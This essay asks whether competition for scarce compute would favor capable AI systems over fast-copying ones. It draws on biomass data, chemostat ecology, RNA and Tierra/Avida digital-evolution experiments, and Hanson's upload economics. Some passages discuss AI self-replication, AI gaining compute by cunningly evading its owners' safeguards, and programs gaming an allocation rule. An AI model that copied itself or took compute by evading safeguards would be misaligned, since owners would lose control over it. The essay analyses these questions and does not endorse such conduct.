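# Whether competition for scarce compute favors capable AI systems over fast-copying ones

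## Microbes, scarce nutrients and the argument from scarce compute

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. It can act not only on organisms but on any *replicator*, meaning anything that copies itself or is copied by others, with differences that the copies inherit. A computer program can be a replicator, and so can an AI system, because its software will run on any suitable machine. If AI systems begin to copy themselves, or if companies keep copying the successful ones and drop the rest, will the systems that become common be the ones that copy fastest or the ones that are good at something else?

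Some people infer from the abundance of bacteria that, if AI systems were under natural selection, simple programs that copy themselves quickly would fill the available machines and capable systems would be rare. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate how much of each kind of organism the planet holds. It measures them by the mass of their carbon, so that organisms of very different sizes can be compared. Of a total of roughly 550 gigatons (billions of metric tons), plants account for about 450, bacteria for 70, animals for 2 and humans for 0.06. Bacteria, which have no neurons, therefore outweigh animals by about 35 to one and humans by more than a thousand to one.

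The general idea behind this inference appears in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), in a note asking AI readers not to make themselves evolve. The note says, "Under selection, what persists is what replicates," and adds that competition for chips and energy has arguably begun. It does not predict that the fastest copiers will win. The inference relies on bacteria for that step, and they are a poor example of it.

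Plants outweigh bacteria by more than six to one, and about 70% of plant biomass is stems and tree trunks, which belong largely to plants that reproduce slowly. The estimate for bacteria is uncertain by about tenfold, but Bar-On and colleagues still put the probability that plants rank first at about 90%. Most bacteria also copy themselves slowly. Some 90% of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, in aquifers and below the seafloor, where cells take from several months to thousands of years to turn over. The remaining bacteria, on land and in the sea, total about 9 gigatons, which is still more than all animals, but by a much smaller margin. A later estimate, *The sizes of life*, found that living mass is concentrated at both ends of the size range, in microbes of about 10^-15 grams and in organisms of about ten tons, mainly plants. The sizes in between hold an order of magnitude less.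 Organisms can do very well without thinking, but these figures give little reason to credit fast copying for it.

### The reply from scarce compute

There is another way to resist the inference, which is to grant the facts about bacteria and deny that they carry over to AI. *Compute* is the processor time and memory that an AI system needs, both for running and for making a copy. Bacteria, the reply goes, live on nutrients that belong to nobody. An AI system has to get its compute from an economy in which somebody owns every machine. The argument has three premises:

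1. Compute is scarce: there is less of it than replicators could use.
2. The owners of compute watch how others use it, and charge for it.
3. More compute pays for more copies, so a variant that wins enough compute outgrows a variant that merely copies fast.

If all of this holds, selection among AI systems should favor *capability*, meaning skill at tasks other than copying. The relevant capabilities are cunning, which gets compute by evading its owners' safeguards; persuasion, which talks people into handing it over; and usefulness, which earns it through work that people will pay for. *Copying speed* is the number of copies a replicator can make per unit of time when resources are not limiting. That condition seldom holds when compute is scarce, so a high copying speed may go unused.

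*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes the same view of the role of owners, at least for the early period. It describes a future in which AI systems design their own successors, and it expects that humans will at first still decide which systems get compute and therefore which lineages multiply. If people later leave those decisions to the systems themselves, the premise about owners weakens.

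*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the link from compute to copies. Selection acts on individuals called "AI instances", each a fixed quantum of compute large enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances bring in revenue and attention, which can finance further instances, and an instance's yield is the number of new instances it finances in a normal cycle. The size of a population therefore measures how much compute a lineage holds, and a large deployed model counts as many instances. A head count would hide the fact that a million tiny programs and one large system may hold equal amounts of compute. Bar-On and colleagues measured populations by their carbon for much the same reason.

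A short formula captures the idea:

w = a/t

Here w is the *fitness* of a variant, its growth rate; a is the compute it obtains per unit of time; and t is the compute needed to make one copy. Suppose a copy of variant F takes 1 unit to make and a copy of variant C takes 4, because C is a bigger and more capable program. If every replicator gets 1 unit a day, each F makes 1 copy a day and each C makes 0.25. Starting with one of each, and with every new copy also replicating, there are 1,024 of F and about 9 of C after ten days. If each C instead gets 6 units a day while each F still gets 1, each C makes 1.5 copies a day, and after ten days there are more than 9,500 of C. In general, C grows faster than F when the ratio of the compute C obtains to the compute F obtains is greater than the ratio of the compute they need per copy, which here is four.

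The example leaves out the compute that C uses to earn its income. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, an instance that provides a service to humans gives up a fraction of the resources it could have put into replication. If C has to use a third of its 6 units for its work, 4 units remain for copying, so it makes 1 copy a day and ties with F. If it has to use more than a third, F multiplies faster. The ten-day figures also assume that compute keeps arriving for every new copy. In a fixed pool, each replicator's income shrinks as the population grows. That slows both variants, but C keeps its lead if their incomes shrink in the same proportion.

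The winner in this example depends on the *allocation rule*, which determines who gets the compute. F wins if the programs get equal shares, but C can win if compute is allocated by performance, even though neither program has changed. Researchers have run evolution under both rules in Avida, a system of self-copying programs that compete for processor time. Compute can also be bought, or a replicator can take it without paying.

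"Fast copier" covers two different traits. One is needing little compute per copy, which helps whenever compute is scarce and every competitor gets the same amount. F has this trait because its t is low. The other is copying speed, defined above as how quickly a replicator multiplies when nothing holds it back. A program might use little compute per copy but multiply slowly, or multiply quickly but waste compute, and microbes show how scarcity affects each kind.

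### What a chemostat rewards

Microbes don't pay for nutrients, but the supply runs out and they compete for what is left, so nutrients are not free in the sense the reply assumes. Ecologists have studied this competition for decades using a simple apparatus called a chemostat, and their theory is exact enough to predict winners.

*Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems* (Hsu, 1993) describes the chemostat, a culture vessel with a pump. Fresh medium flows in at a constant rate and an equal volume of culture flows out, carrying cells with it. The medium contains plenty of everything the microbes need except one nutrient, which alone limits their growth. The dilution rate, D, is the flow rate divided by the volume of the vessel. A species has to grow at rate D just to replace the cells that wash out, much as the copyable minds in some economic models have to keep earning enough to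 rent their hardware.

How fast a species actually grows depends on the concentration of the scarce nutrient, R. The usual assumption is a curve that rests on the experiments of the French biologist Jacques Monod:

growth rate = mR/(K + R)

The maximum growth rate, m, is the rate that the species approaches when the nutrient is abundant. It is the microbe's copying speed. K is the concentration at which the species grows at half its maximum rate, so a species with a low K grows well even when there is little to take up. The population holds steady when growth equals loss. Setting mR/(K + R) equal to D and solving for R gives the break-even concentration, which ecologists call R*:

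R* = KD/(m - D)

A species multiplies when the nutrient concentration is above its R* and washes out when it is below. Hsu surveys the proof that when two species share a vessel whose incoming medium could support either alone, the species with the lower R*, which can live on less of the nutrient, survives and the other goes extinct. The nutrient concentration settles at the survivor's R*.

For example, suppose D is 0.2 per hour. Species A grows fast, with m = 1.0 per hour and K = 5. Species B is slower, with m = 0.5 per hour and K = 0.5. (K and R can be in any unit of concentration, as long as both use the same one.) Then A has an R* of 5 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25, and B has an R* of 0.5 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.33. Their growth rates per hour at several concentrations are as follows.

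| Nutrient concentration | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Suppose A has the vessel to itself. It multiplies until it has drawn the nutrient down to 1.25, where its growth just covers its losses. Then a few cells of B get in. At 1.25 they grow at 0.36 per hour against a loss of 0.2, so their number doubles in about four and a half hours. As they multiply, they draw the nutrient down further, and A can no longer replace the cells it loses. By the time the nutrient nears 0.33, A is halving about every five hours. In rich medium, at a concentration of 50, A instead grows almost twice as fast as B and takes over.

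Speed helps even under scarcity, because a higher m also lowers R*. B wins here because its K is a tenth of A's, which outweighs its m being half of A's. The formula also allows a species that is both fast and thrifty, which would beat both A and B.

S. R. Hansen and S. P. Hubbell published the best-known test of the theory in 1980. They grew each strain on its own, with the amino acid tryptophan as the scarce nutrient, and measured m and K. From these they calculated which of two strains should win, then grew them together. In the first experiment, a strain of *Escherichia coli* competed with a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The second used two variants of the *E. coli* strain, each resistant to an antibiotic that harmed the other. Hsu reports that the predicted strain won both times, even though it started out much rarer than its rival. In the third experiment, Hansen and Hubbell added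 just enough of one antibiotic to make the two variants' R* values almost equal, and neither variant displaced the other during the 120-hour experiment.

These results strongly support the rule, since the predictions came first and the starting conditions favored the losers. They are more limited as evidence about slow and fast growers, because under the rule the competitor with the lower R* wins, and that can be the fast grower. The rule has also held up fairly well in other tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported it, and a review of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae and other photosynthetic microbes) in which all but two strongly supported it. Ecologists know much less about how well it predicts winners in nature, where conditions keep changing.

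*Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition* (Winkler, Boets and colleagues, 2017) describes a direct contest between a slow species and a fast one, both bacteria that live on nitrite. *Nitrospira* grows at no more than about 0.67 per day but does well on very little nitrite, with a K of about 0.12 milligrams of nitrogen per liter. *Nitrobacter* can reach about 1 per day and has a K of about 1.5. The researchers kept a reactor of *Nitrobacter* at a dilution rate of about 0.6 per day and injected enough *Nitrospira* to make up a quarter of the cells. In their simulation, *Nitrospira* displaced *Nitrobacter* in about 100 hours, and genetic measurements of the mixture followed the simulation. The same thing seems to happen in sewage works, where engineers thought *Nitrobacter* consumed most of the nitrite until molecular analysis showed that *Nitrospira* was dominant.

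But the outcome depended on the dilution rate. In the simulation, raising it from 0.58 to 0.63 per day lengthened the slow species' takeover from 100 hours to more than 1,000. Above about 0.64 the fast species won, although the slow one could have survived alone up to 0.67. The formula for R* gives the same crossing point with these values of m and K. Winkler and colleagues did not observe the reversal in a reactor, and it occurs only in a very narrow range, but the reason for it is general. When individuals disappear quickly, a species has to grow quickly to persist, and the nutrient level has to be high enough to allow that. If AI systems were competing in something like a chemostat, frequent deletion of copies would act like a high dilution rate and restore some of the advantage that fast copying loses under scarcity.

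When food is plentiful, faster-growing microbes outcompete slower ones. *Survival of the first rather than the fittest* reports a contest between two strains of the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* in regularly fed liquid cultures. Alone, one strain grew at 0.627 per hour and the other at 0.329. Together, the ratio of slow cells to fast ones fell at a rate of 0.291 per hour, almost exactly the difference between the two growth rates. The original inference about AI assumes conditions like these, which do occur, but only for as long as the food lasts.

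### A slow bacterium that fills the sea

*Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* reports that most of what biologists know about microbial physiology comes from a few fast-growing laboratory species, but slow growers dominate most ecosystems. The review warns that the usual division of bacteria into fast growers for rich conditions and slow growers for poor ones may be too simple, though its main example is hard to dispute.

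That example is SAR11, a group of ocean bacteria whose best-known member is *Pelagibacter ubique*. *SAR11 ecotypes across ocean basins change with depth* reports that the group makes up about a quarter of all planktonic cells and up to half of the bacterial and archaeal cells in the sea. *Co-culture and biogeography of Prochlorococcus and SAR11* puts the worldwide total at 2.4 × 10^28 cells. SAR11 cells take days to double, whereas the faster *Shewanella* strain, growing at 0.627 per hour, doubles in a little over an hour.

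*Pelagibacter* manages this in two ways, which correspond to the two terms in w = a/t. First, it is good at taking up scarce nutrients, which raises a if a now stands for nutrients. Its cells are tiny, with a volume of 0.015 to 0.058 cubic micrometers in the measurements that *Elemental Composition, Phosphorous Uptake, and Characteristics of Growth of a SAR11 Strain* cites, so they have a large surface area relative to their volume. Their membranes also carry many transporters that bind nutrients at very low concentrations.

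The cells also need few resources to copy themselves. The genome has only about 1.3 million base pairs, as *Nano-Sized and Filterable Bacteria and Archaea* notes, and *Pelagibacter* is among the smallest free-living cells known. Biologists explain this small size by genome streamlining, which *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data* describes. Copying DNA uses resources, so selection tends to remove DNA that does nothing. Selection is most efficient in very large populations, where even a change that saves few resources can spread.

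*Pelagibacter* is highly specialized for living on very scarce nutrients, but this has not made it more versatile. It has lost abilities that other bacteria keep. It cannot use a sudden pulse of food, and it needs vitamin B1 from its surroundings. It also needs sulfur in a reduced form, such as the amino acid methionine, because it lacks part of the usual pathway for processing sulfate.

*Functional and ecological drivers of bacterial interactions in glacier-fed stream biofilms* provides similar evidence. The researchers grew bacterial strains in pairs and ranked each strain by how many others it excluded. The strains that excluded the most others tended to live on a narrower range of foods and to turn more of the carbon they took up into growth. This is a correlation among strains from one unusual habitat, so I would not rely much on it alone.

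The reply's first premise already holds for microbes, whose food is scarce and who compete hard for it. Fast copiers often lose to microbes that are thrifty and good at taking up nutrients, but the winners show no sign of intelligence. If compute reached AI systems the way nutrients reach a cell in the open ocean, in small amounts available to any system that can absorb them, the likely winner would be a very small program that wastes nothing. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't show that competition favors capable systems. The argument also needs its premise about owners, because the owner of a data center can monitor who uses its compute and ask for something in return, while nutrients in seawater have no owner.

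Livestock are a case in the biomass census where owners do allocate the resources. Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs, contain about 0.1 gigatons of carbon, compared with 0.007 for all wild mammals. Poultry outweigh wild birds about threefold. Cattle reached this position because farmers who wanted meat, milk and labor gave them land and feed, not because they bred quickly or outsmarted their competitors. An allocation rule can therefore overturn the ranking that copying speed would produce, and it favors whatever the owners want. But it applies only to the resources the owners control, and the bacteria of land and sea still outweigh all the world's livestock by about ninety to one.

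## Free and earned processor time in evolving programs, 1967 to 2003

With molecules in a test tube or programs in a computer, an experimenter can start from the same replicator each time, change how replicators get their resources, and see what evolves. Nobody can do this with the history of cattle. One of the earliest such experiments gave replicators all their resources, so they had nothing to do but get copied.

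### RNA with nothing to do but multiply

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to a virus's genetic molecules if they only had to multiply as fast as possible. They used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes consist of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, which is copied by an enzyme called a replicase. Inside a bacterium, the RNA must also encode the virus's protein coat and parts of the replicase, because a virus that lacks these leaves no descendants.

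They mixed virus RNA with purified replicase and the building blocks of new RNA, and kept the mixture at 35°C for 20 minutes. Then they moved 0.02 of the 0.25 milliliters into a tube of fresh replicase and building blocks. They did this 74 times. From the 14th transfer on, they cut the time in each tube in stages, from 20 minutes to 5. Only chains finished by the next transfer could pass on copies, and shorter chains take less time to finish.

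After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and was producing new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Most of the speedup came from the shorter length, since a chain 17% as long yields about six copies for the same amount of synthesis. The remaining factor of about 2.6 came from faster synthesis, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the short version also interacted better with the enzyme. Random fragments of the virus RNA cannot complete a round of copying, but the surviving RNA could because it had kept what the replicase needs to copy it.

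This was a single series of transfers under extreme conditions. Any RNA that reached a new tube got fresh enzyme and building blocks, much like the regularly fed cultures of *Shewanella* in which the faster strain won. The experiment shows how much a replicator can shed when only copying matters. To compare allocation rules, researchers needed finer control over a replicator's supply, so they turned to replicators in computers.

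### Equal slices in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which short self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that Tierra is a virtual computer simulated by software on a real one. He chose this design partly for safety, since programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

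Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which can only copy itself. It calculates its length by searching memory for the patterns that mark its beginning and end and subtracting one position from the other. Then it requests a free block of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own virtual processor and does the same. The first copy takes 839 steps, about ten per instruction copied. Tierra occasionally flips a bit at random, so the programs come to differ, and their copies inherit the differences. When memory is about 80% full, a routine Ray named the reaper begins to delete programs, mainly old ones and ones that have generated many errors.

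The programs take turns on the processor. Ray could make the number of steps in a turn proportional to a program's length, L, raised to a power p. Since the compute that one copy costs is also roughly proportional to L, the formula w = a/t becomes

w ∝ L^p / L = L^(p − 1)

If p is 0, every program gets an equal slice, and shorter programs multiply faster. If p is 1, length makes no difference. If p is greater than 1, longer programs have the advantage.

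The programs evolved as the formula predicts. Under rules that favored short programs, they shrank to a limit of 30 instructions in one run, 27 in another and 22 in a third. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, while the ancestor needed 839. When length made no difference, programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. When the rule favored long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. None of these programs received processor time for performing tasks, so a long program is not necessarily a capable one.

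Ray also ran contests with mutation switched off, under a rule that favored short programs. Of 20 programs of different lengths, only the eight shortest were left after 30 million steps. In two-way contests, a program of 79 instructions took about six million steps to eliminate one of 93. The same program eliminated one of 89 instructions in less than a million steps, because the longer program took about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. Length mattered only as one factor in the compute needed to make a copy, which is t in the formula.

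Some of the short programs lacked the code to copy themselves. One flipped bit can turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the pattern that marks its end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run their neighbors' code, so these offspring can use the copying routine of any intact program nearby. Ray called them parasites. A parasite has less to copy than its host and outcompetes it until hosts become scarce. Then most parasites have no copying routine within reach, and the hosts recover.

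Other programs, called hyper-parasites, evolved a way to exploit the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite. The routine also replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. A program could therefore get more than its slice of compute even though processor time was free. This is a very primitive case of cunning, in the sense used in the argument from scarce compute, and it did not require a bigger program, since the hyper-parasite that Ray describes had 80 instructions, as many as the ancestor. Programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only in groups later displaced the hyper-parasites, and 27-instruction cheaters then invaded those groups.

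Programs also evolved to exploit the allocation rule. In one run Ray set each program's slice equal to the size of its memory block, which he assumed would match the size of the program. This should have made length irrelevant. After 15 billion steps, he found a program with only 36 instructions that requested blocks of 72 and so received twice the processor time. It needed three extra steps in each pass through its copying loop, but this slowdown was small compared with the gain in processor time.

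### How an Avida organism earns processor time

Ray proposed inserting useful code into self-copying programs and rewarding them with processor time according to how well the code worked. Avida, the system behind most later experiments of this kind, applies the same idea to simple logic problems. Its replicators are called digital organisms. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), describe one in detail. It consists of a genome, which is a circular list of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and a virtual processor with a small amount of working memory. Its life goes as follows:

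1. The processor works through the genome in order, and each instruction it executes uses up one unit of processor time.
2. Some instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time. Copying sometimes substitutes, inserts or deletes an instruction.
3. Other instructions, if the genome has them in a suitable order, read in numbers, combine them and output a result.
4. If the result is the correct answer to a logic function that the experimenter rewards, the organism gets processor time at a higher rate. It therefore runs its whole genome faster, including the part that makes copies.
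5. When the copy is complete, the organism divides. The offspring takes a neighboring place or its parent's, and the organism that was there dies.

The numbers are strings of 32 ones and zeros. Avida's only logic instruction, nand, compares two strings position by position and gives 0 where both have a 1 and 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 yield 0111. An organism has to build every other function out of nand. The hardest in the set is EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever the two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 yield 1001. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus instructions that move the intermediate results into place.

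Lenski and colleagues made the reward double with each additional nand operation that a function requires.

| Function | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

The rewards for different functions are multiplied together. An organism that performs both NOT and AND gets eight times the basic rate, and one that performs all nine functions gets 2^25 (more than 33 million) times the basic rate. Few employers increase pay this steeply for additional skills, which affects how far the results apply to a market.

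These earnings come out of a fixed budget. *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, by Adami, Ofria and Collier, describes a setup in which a population executes an average of 30 instructions per organism in each update, Avida's unit of time. The experimenter owns all the compute, which is scarce because an organism that wins a larger share leaves less for the others.

### The same organisms under different rules

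In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution* (2003), Ofria, Adami and Collier used Avida to separate two pressures on genome length. *Compression selection* favors shorter replicators, because every additional instruction takes time to copy. *Transmission selection* favors traits that gain a larger share of resources, even if they slow copying. In terms of w = a/t, compression selection lowers t and transmission selection raises a.

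Each population could hold 3,600 organisms and ran for 50,000 updates. Ofria and colleagues ran 100 trials at each setting and averaged the results, which limited the effect of chance in any single run.

To isolate compression selection, Ofria and colleagues took organisms that had evolved in a complex world, where logic operations earned processor time, and moved them to a world where every organism got the same share whatever it did. Code for logic operations now earned nothing but still took time to copy. The organisms lost this code, so their genomes became shorter and the average time to make a copy fell. The experiment was designed as a digital counterpart of the RNA experiment, and equal shares had the same effect on the organisms as on the virus RNA, though the two differed in almost every physical respect.

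The experiments on transmission selection started with an organism of 20 instructions that could only copy itself. They ran in three worlds, where 0, 10 or 78 different operations earned extra processor time. The results for all four settings were as follows.

| Paid operations | Basic share of processor time | Starting organism | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal for all | Complex | Shorter genomes, faster copying |
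| 0 | Proportional to genome length | Simple | No functions beyond copying |
| 10 | Proportional to genome length | Simple | Longer genomes, slower copying, higher fitness |
| 78 | Proportional to genome length | Simple | Still longer genomes, slower copying, higher fitness |

In the worlds that rewarded operations with extra processor time, organisms needed more steps to make each copy as they acquired new operations. The extra processor time more than made up for this, so they still multiplied faster. The third premise of the argument from scarce compute, that a variant which wins enough compute outgrows one that merely copies fast, held in these runs. The winners earned their compute by performing the operations the experimenters had chosen to reward.

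### What it took to evolve the hardest function

The averages that Ofria and colleagues report do not show how hard any particular skill was to evolve. Lenski and colleagues studied this by tracking the evolution of one logic function, EQU. They began every population with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but performed no logic functions. Their starting genome had 50 instructions, 15 necessary for efficient copying and 35 filler. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, long enough for nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor.

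When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. In those populations, the parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU first appeared in an organism with 60 instructions, 35 of which it needed to perform the function. At the end of that run, the most common organism had 83 instructions and performed all nine functions.

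In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, and in 13 it made copying less efficient. Twenty of the 23 mutations would have been harmful on balance without the extra processor time that EQU earned, and selection kept them because of that reward.

Lenski and colleagues then withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions in each of 36 worlds. Each world had ten populations, and 124 of the 360 populations still evolved EQU. That is 34%, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, a difference small enough to be chance. No single simpler function was essential. But when they rewarded only EQU, at the same high rate, none of 50 populations evolved it.

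Those 50 populations failed even though they tried more genomes, about 21 million on average against 12 million in the populations that earned rewards for everything. They tried more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. The reward for EQU was always available, but no organism could reach it, so it exerted no selection and the organisms evolved as if only copying mattered.

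Very high pay for very difficult work will therefore not make replicators more capable if they can't do any of the easier work that leads up to it. This obstacle is probably smaller for AI systems, because they can already do many things that people pay for and their developers change them on purpose. An Avida organism depends on random copying errors, and nearly every intermediate step has to be useful or at least harmless.

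### Long genomes at no extra charge

Both experiments have the same important limitation. In the paid worlds, Ofria and colleagues gave each organism processor time in proportion to the length of its genome, in order to neutralize compression selection. Suppose an organism has a genome of length L, its functions multiply its processor time by b, and it executes c steps for every instruction it copies. Then a is proportional to bL, while t equals cL, so

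w ∝ bL/(cL) = b/c

Length cancels out because an organism with twice as many instructions takes twice as long to copy but gets twice the processor time to do it. Any steps it spends computing answers still raise c and slow its copying, but the additional code alone doesn't slow it.

Lenski and colleagues used the same rule, giving every organism processor time in proportion to its genome length, multiplied by its rewards. Neither experiment pitted a long, skilled organism against a short, fast one when length carried its full disadvantage. Compression selection won when it acted without transmission selection, and transmission selection won when the experimenters had switched compression selection off.

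Without the adjustment for length, fitness would be proportional to b/(cL). A rough calculation of the difference the rule could make compares a bare copier of 15 instructions, the number Lenski's ancestor needed for efficient copying, with organisms of 60 instructions that each perform one function. The calculation assumes that c is the same for all of them and sets the bare copier's fitness to 1.

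| Organism | Instructions | Fitness if length is free | Fitness if length has its full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare copier | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Performs NOT | 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Performs AND | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Performs EQU | 60 | 32 | 8 |

If longer organisms get no extra processor time to offset their length, the bare copier beats the organism that performs NOT and ties with the one that performs AND. Performing EQU is still an advantage, and an organism with all nine functions and 83 instructions would be ahead by a factor of about six million. So the adjustment for length probably matters little once organisms have several skills, at least on Lenski's generous scale of rewards, but it could matter a great deal at the beginning. Selection would tend to remove the 35 filler instructions before mutations could turn them into anything useful, and the small rewards for the first functions might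 not make up for the time needed to copy their code. Since EQU depended on those earlier functions, a population could get stuck as bare copiers even though much fitter organisms were possible.

Experiments suggest that programs that can only copy themselves do not easily evolve other functions. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started with such a program, 15 instructions long, and evolved Avida populations of various sizes from it for 250,000 generations. At most population sizes, the median number of functions gained was zero. It was one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 organisms and four in populations of ten. Selection is weak in populations that small, so slightly harmful insertions can spread by chance, and some later become useful. However, 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out.

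The clearest example of an Avida setup with both pressures is in Avida-ED, a version of the software for teaching. Its lab book defines fitness as a/t, with energy in place of compute. According to the book, performing a function tends to increase the energy needed to produce an offspring, and organisms are "always under selection to reduce offspring cost" even when functions earn rewards. The argument from scarce compute is about this same contest, but a student exercise is no substitute for a hundred measured trials. The experiments in *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) also rewarded logic tasks on top of any improvement in copying. They do not settle the matter either, because an organism can copy better without getting shorter, by using fewer steps per instruction.

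One pressure toward short genomes did remain in the paid worlds. The more instructions a genome has, the more likely it is that copying will damage one of them. If each instruction has a probability R of mutating, the chance of a perfect copy is

F = (1 − R)^L

Ofria and colleagues used an R of 0.75%, at which a genome of 20 instructions is copied intact 86% of the time and one of 100 instructions only 47% of the time. Some mutations are harmless, which reduces the penalty for length. In further trials with length fixed at 100 instructions, populations at higher mutation rates evolved genomes in which a larger fraction of mutations were harmless. Genomes grew despite the penalty in worlds where programs could earn processor time, which makes the result somewhat stronger than if length had carried no penalty.

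At high enough mutation rates, the penalty on long genomes outweighs their benefits. Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, evolved Avida organisms for 200,000 generations at six rates, from 0.25% to 10% per instruction. At low rates the genomes grew and acquired functions, and at high rates they stayed short and acquired fewer. When the researchers swapped the lowest and highest rates halfway through, the long genomes began to shrink and the short ones began to grow. Computers normally copy files almost without error, so mutation should do little to limit the size of AI systems. The extra compute and storage that larger models need is still a substantial limit, but the Avida experiments compensated longer genomes for that burden.

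### An employer that checks every answer

The experimenters also decided what counted as useful. They could have rewarded any behavior the software can detect, and the organisms would have been under pressure to produce it. Logic functions have no value to anyone outside the experiment. The organisms evolved skill at the tasks on the list, so these results support the claim that earned compute favors capability only for the capabilities the owner rewards.

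Avida also checks the work perfectly. An organism gets the reward for EQU only if all 32 positions of its output are right, and it cannot collect the reward again by repeating the answer. Sounding convincing would not earn it any reward, so these experiments reward only usefulness, out of the three capabilities in the argument. Tierra's memory rule was a much poorer check, as the program with the oversized block showed. Buyers of real services are often closer to Ray's position, because they see only part of what they pay for.

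Avida also gives every organism a free basic share of processor time for as long as it lives, even if it computes nothing. A neighbor's offspring may replace it, but unlike a business, it never has to earn enough to cover the cost of the machine it runs on.

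## Copyable minds that must rent their hardware, 1994 to 2026

The economic theory of replicators that do have to pay for their machines is older than the Avida experiments. It began with a thought experiment in Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) about what would happen to wages if anyone could copy a skilled worker as easily as a file.

Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, supposed that researchers would learn to model the small parts of a brain before they learned to design intelligence from scratch. Technicians could then scan a person's brain and run the model on a computer. The result, which Hanson called an upload, would behave like the original person. Technicians could make one without understanding how it thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

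### Wages when workers are easy to copy

A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an upload would start work at once with all the skills of the original. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories built hardware for them, provided someone paid for the hardware.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her exist. The argument goes as follows:

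1. She agrees to a copy if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living.
2. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its earnings.
3. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers the wage.
4. Copying goes on until the wage reaches her minimum.

Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could drive wages down, as long as there were too many of them to agree on keeping wages high. Pay for contract lawyers would fall to about the lowest wage any capable upload would accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of that upload. If no upload knew a trade, copies could borrow money to learn it.

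Hanson measures these wages per unit of work done. An upload on faster hardware drafts more contracts in an hour, but the speed pays only if the additional contracts bring in more than the faster hardware costs. Hanson thinks early uploads might do better to run at ordinary speed, because the people and machines around them would be slow.

Wages could stop falling if capable uploads decided that further copies were not worth making, or if incomes reached subsistence, below which workers would be too unproductive to earn even their reduced living. Hanson expects wages to fall to subsistence, because the uploads willing to work for the least would leave the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such uploads as borrowers. An upload's subsistence needs are mainly processors, power and cooling, so wages would end up close to the cost of hardware.

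Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might also fill nearly all jobs. This could happen if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload, or if hardware is cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast, because the earliest uploads would then gain a lead in experience that later ones could not make up. Hanson sees a limit in creative trades, where a large group of copies who think alike could be at a disadvantage.

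Every upload in this economy can be copied about equally quickly, so success depends on being able to pay for the next copy's hardware. Hanson argues that uploads that copy themselves wildly, because they like having many copies, would become more numerous for a while but eventually fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Selection would favor whatever produces the most wealth for buying copies over many generations. This supports the third premise of the argument from scarce compute, but only where every copy has to pay for its hardware, because a wild copier with free or stolen hardware would not be limited by money.

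Hanson extended the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), with "em" short for "emulation". In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the book's technology for the sake of argument but complained that Hanson did not reason rigorously from it. The forecast behind the book has also proved poor so far. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson reports that veteran AI researchers usually thought their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, a rate at which the whole journey would take two to four centuries. AI systems now do a great deal of paid work, and nobody has uploaded a human brain.

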